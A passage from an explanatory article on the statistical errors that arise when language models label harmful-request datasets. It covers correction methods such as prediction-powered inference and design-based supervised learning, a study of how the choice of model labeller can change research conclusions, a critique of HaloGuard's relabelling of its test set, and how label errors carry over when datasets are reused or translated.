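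This method avoids dividing by a small number, so it is more stable. However, it works only on the pool the audit came from, because precision changes with the mix of requests. In a pool with 500 fraud, 300 hacking and 200 self-harm requests, the same labeller would use the self-harm label 193 times and be right 93% of the time. Applying the old precision of 74% would give an estimate of about 148 self-harm requests instead of 200. Inverting the matrix would still give 200 if the labeller's error rates were the same in both pools.

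*Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) shows how to attach an interval to such an estimate. A model labelled 3,850 segments of British police logs for signs of vulnerability, and people reviewed 250 of them. The researchers drew a new sample of 250 from the reviewed segments, with repeats allowed, and calculated how often each model label should have been a different one. They used those rates to relabel all the segments at random and counted the results. They repeated this process 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the counts as the interval. The correction lowered the estimates for all four types of vulnerability, because the model had flagged too many segments.

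### Corrected totals don't repair labels

After the correction, the builder knows that the pool contains about 50 self-harm requests, but not which 15 or so of the 60 labelled as self-harm are wrong, or which five self-harm requests lack the label. A corrected total is enough to describe a dataset's contents, but not to choose requests for a benchmark.

For a small category, the obvious solution is to have people read every request with the label. Reading sixty requests takes little time, and removing the wrong ones raises precision to the level of the human readers. About 45 requests would remain. If the benchmark needs 50, writing or collecting five more is probably easier than searching the other 940 for the five that the labeller missed. Some of the new requests should be indirect, since labellers often miss those.

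### Combining human and model labels

Two related methods estimate totals from a few human labels and many model labels without needing the full confusion matrix. Prediction-powered inference starts from the share of requests that people put in a category in a random audit. It then adjusts for the difference between the audit and the whole pool, as measured by the model's labels:

estimate = human share in audit + λ × (model share in pool − model share in audit).

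Suppose the pool is ten times as large as in the earlier example, so the model labels 605 of 10,000 requests (6.05%) as self-harm. People read a random sample of 500 requests and find that 20 (4%) are about self-harm. The model had labelled 25 of those 500 (5%) as self-harm, so by chance the sample has a smaller share of apparent self-harm requests than the pool. With λ = 1, the estimate is 4% + (6.05% − 5%) = 5.05%, or 505 requests. The human labels alone would have given 400, and the true number is 500.

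The model's labels don't have to be accurate for this to work, because any consistent error appears in both of the model's shares, but more accurate labels give a more precise estimate. With this labeller, the 95% margin of error is about 120 requests, compared with about 185 for 500 human labels alone. Reducing the margin to 120 with only human labels would take about 1,100 of them.

The factor λ determines how much weight the model's labels get. At 0, the method ignores them. PPI++, a refined version, chooses the value that gives the least variation, which in this example would be about 0.74. Fiedler found that PPI++ was more stable than the inversion formula when the labeller was weak. Unlike inversion, it requires the audit to represent the pool. Lee and colleagues show that the basic method becomes biased if the audit has a different mix of categories from the pool, even when the labeller's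 error rates stay the same.

Design-based supervised learning allows the builder to read some kinds of request more often than others. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduced it for social science. The builder must know each request's chance of being in the audit, and that chance can't be zero. In its simplest form, every request gets a corrected value:

corrected value = model label + (human label − model label) / chance of selection.

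A label counts as 1 for self-harm and 0 for anything else, and a request that nobody reads keeps the model's label. Suppose people read all 605 requests that the model labelled self-harm and one in ten of the other 9,395. Each wrong self-harm label becomes 0. Each missed self-harm request they find among the others counts as 0 + (1 − 0) / 0.1 = 10, because it also represents nine that nobody read. On average, people would confirm 450 of the self-harm labels and find five missed requests, giving an estimated total of 450 + 50 = 500 self-harm requests.

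This takes about 1,545 human labels and gives a margin of error of about 40 requests. A random audit with the same number of labels would give a margin of about 65 requests using the prediction-powered method. Reading the whole small category also corrects its labels, which a random audit doesn't do.

The original method applied to regressions in which the label was the outcome, and it required the full collection at the start. It also treats the human labels as correct. According to Fang and colleagues, the R package *dsl* can now also correct labels used as explanatory variables. A builder could use it to test whether a request's category affects how often models refuse it. The Python package *ppi_py* computes prediction-powered estimates.

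### How the choice of labeller changes findings

Labelling errors distort a comparison most when error rates differ between the groups. Suppose English and Hausa pools each contain 50 self-harm requests in 1,000, and the labeller finds 90% of the English ones but only 60% of the Hausa ones. If there are no false positives, it labels 45 English requests and 30 Hausa requests as self-harm, so the Hausa pool wrongly appears to contain fewer of them.

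In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated labelling errors with 10,000 medical records. They set the true effect of a drug on side effects at 1.0. A labeller that was right 85% of the time and made random mistakes led to an estimate of 0.62. Two others were right about 94% of the time, but one missed side effects mainly among treated patients, which led to an estimate of 0.37, and the other missed them mainly among untreated patients, which led to 1.43. Both estimates were further from the truth than the one from the less accurate labeller.

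Yang and Wang then repeated a published trial of a reading programme, using eight language models instead of people to grade the young pupils' essays. The grades from all eight showed that the programme helped, but the estimated effect ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, compared with 0.44 from the human grades. A model's agreement with the human grades was a poor predictor of how close its estimate came to the original effect. Scores from gpt-oss-120B had the highest correlation with the human grades (0.73), but Gemma 3 27B (0.65) came closest to the original effect. In a second study, on how Russian state television assigns credit and blame, using some of the models reversed the finding.

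A builder who reports that one source has twice as much hate speech as another is making the same kind of comparison, although grading essays is more subjective than recognising a request for a phishing email. Labelling a few hundred requests from each source with a second model would show whether the finding depends on the labeller, but it wouldn't reveal errors that both models make.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured the problem on a much larger scale in *Large Language Model Hacking*. They collected 37 labelling tasks from published social science research, such as judging whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen models, each run with several prompts, produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than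 Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis once with the human labels and once with each set of model labels.

A conclusion counted as wrong if the model labels created a significant difference, hid one or reversed its direction. The study combined these errors into a single risk that gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. The risk ranged from 31% for the best models to 50% for the smallest, compared with about 62% for conclusions drawn at random. With GPT-4o's labels, 26% of the tests with no real difference showed a significant one. Of the tests with a real difference, 32% missed it and 4% reversed it. Even when the conclusion was right, the estimated size of the difference was off by 41% on average.

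Highly accurate labels could still lead to wrong conclusions. In one task, some labels with an F1 of 0.93 did so half the time. Researchers could usually get the result they wanted by choosing the model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses without a real difference, at least one combination produced a significant difference. A paper that reports one labeller and one prompt should therefore also report how many others were tried.

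These rates are probably too high for current labellers, since the newest models in the study date from 2025. The measure is also strict. A result that moves from just below the significance threshold to just above it counts as a wrong conclusion, even if the estimate barely changes. Errors were most common near that threshold.

### The cost of correction

Baumann and colleagues also tested ways to reduce false positives with human labels. Mixing some human labels into the model's labels without correction left the false positive rate at 30% or more. Using 100 human labels alone reduced it to about 10%. Confidence-driven inference, which chooses which texts people should read and corrects the estimate, reduced it to the intended 5% with the same number of human labels. Design-based supervised learning also lowered it considerably.

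With the corrections, the share of real differences that the tests missed or reversed was up to 60 percentage points higher than with the uncorrected mixture. This happens because a corrected estimate includes the uncertainty about the labeller's errors, so its interval is wider and more often includes zero. With 1,000 human labels and no model labels, the overall risk was about 20%, lower than with any method that used a model.

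The comparison somewhat favours human labels, because the study treated them as free of error and, where several people had labelled a text, removed the texts on which they disagreed. Real human labels for harmful requests would contain mistakes. The result still matters for builders who only want to describe a dataset. If they want to know whether fraud is more common than self-harm in a pool of 50,000 requests, carefully labelling 1,000 random ones may give a better answer than using uncorrected model labels for all 50,000. Builders who want to turn the pool into a benchmark still need a label for every request.

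### HaloGuard's rescoring

Errors in gold labels also change classifiers' scores. *HaloGuard 1.0*, which presents a family of classifiers that detect harmful prompts, reviews 1,420 cases in which its classifier disagreed with the labels in an English test set. Under the developers' own written rules, the test label was wrong in 731 cases (51.5%) and the classifier was wrong in 648 (45.6%), while 41 were left unresolved.

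Nearly all the supposed labelling errors were prompts labelled "harmful" that the developers considered safe. The developers judged the label wrong in 77% of cases where the label was "harmful" and the classifier answered "safe", but in only 3% of cases where the label was "safe" and the classifier answered "harmful". The disputed "harmful" prompts included requests for a joke about men, a plan for world domination and 20 paraphrases of "I hate you". Correcting the labels changed the smaller classifier's results.

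| | Original labels | After the developers' corrections |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.909 | 0.953 |
| Harmful prompts missed | 9.5% | 3.1% |
| Safe prompts flagged | 4.3% | 3.2% |

The false-positive rate fell mainly because the corrections added prompts to the "safe" group. The developers still accept 97% of the classifier's false alarms as real errors instead of attributing them all to labelling errors, which makes their review more credible. The examples are also persuasive, since few people would call a joke about men harmful.

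But the classifier's developers decided which labels were wrong, using the same rules that had shaped its training data. A prompt on which those rules are unusually permissive would count as mislabelled, even if its label was correct under the test set's own policy. The 0.953 therefore partly measures how well the classifier follows its developers' rules.

The developers describe the corrected scores as a conservative lower bound because they didn't review every disagreement between the classifier and the labels. But like GLiGuard's developers, they reviewed none of the cases where the two agreed. If a classifier agreed with the labels on 9,300 of 10,000 prompts and both were wrong on 1% of those, 93 wrong answers would still count as correct. The published corrections also cover only HaloGuard's own two models, so the new scores can't be compared with other classifiers' original ones. A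 fair rescoring would test every classifier on labels corrected by outsiders.

### How errors spread when datasets are reused

When researchers test a classifier against labels from a model, the classifier loses points wherever it is right and the model is wrong. A perfect classifier would have a measured accuracy of 87.9% on the 1,000 requests from the first example. Its measured recall for self-harm would be 74%, because the other 26% of requests with that label are about something else. A classifier that copied all the model's mistakes would score 100%.

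*Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) considers a medical diagnostic model with a true detection rate of 95%, tested on labels from a language model. When 10% of patients had the disease and the language model wrongly labelled more than 5% of the healthy patients as ill, every estimate of the detection rate was below 95%. The distortion was greater for rarer diseases. For harmful requests, the scores for the rarest categories are likewise the least reliable.

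A classifier trained on the labels learns the labeller's consistent errors, and a test on other requests from the same dataset scores those errors as correct. Only a test with independent human labels can reveal them.

Errors also accumulate when one dataset's labels are used to produce another's. Suppose a classifier is trained on the example's labels and makes errors in reproducing them at the same rates as the original labeller made errors. A true self-harm request now gets the right label about 81% of the time instead of 90%. The share of fraud requests labelled self-harm rises from 2% to 3.7%, and only 58% of the new self-harm labels are right. A classifier that learned mainly the clear pattern in the labels might do better.

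Translating a test set can also copy its labelling errors into each new language, as in RabakBench. PolyGuardPrompts, a safety test set in 17 languages, consists partly of translated prompts from WildGuardMix. People checked the translations, but a wrong label normally carries over, so one error can look like independent evidence from many languages. HaloGuard's developers tested their classifiers on both PolyGuardPrompts and WildGuardTest, which comes from the same project as WildGuardMix, so similar scores on the two are weak evidence that the labels in either are right.

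Reused labels can also carry over an unclear policy, as with HarmBench's undefined categories.

To limit these problems, a builder should keep each request's original ID, source label and labeller with the new label. If someone later corrects the source dataset, the builder can then find every copy and translation of the affected requests. Copies of a request should also be either all in the training set or all in the test set. Otherwise, a classifier can raise its score by repeating a wrong label from its training data.
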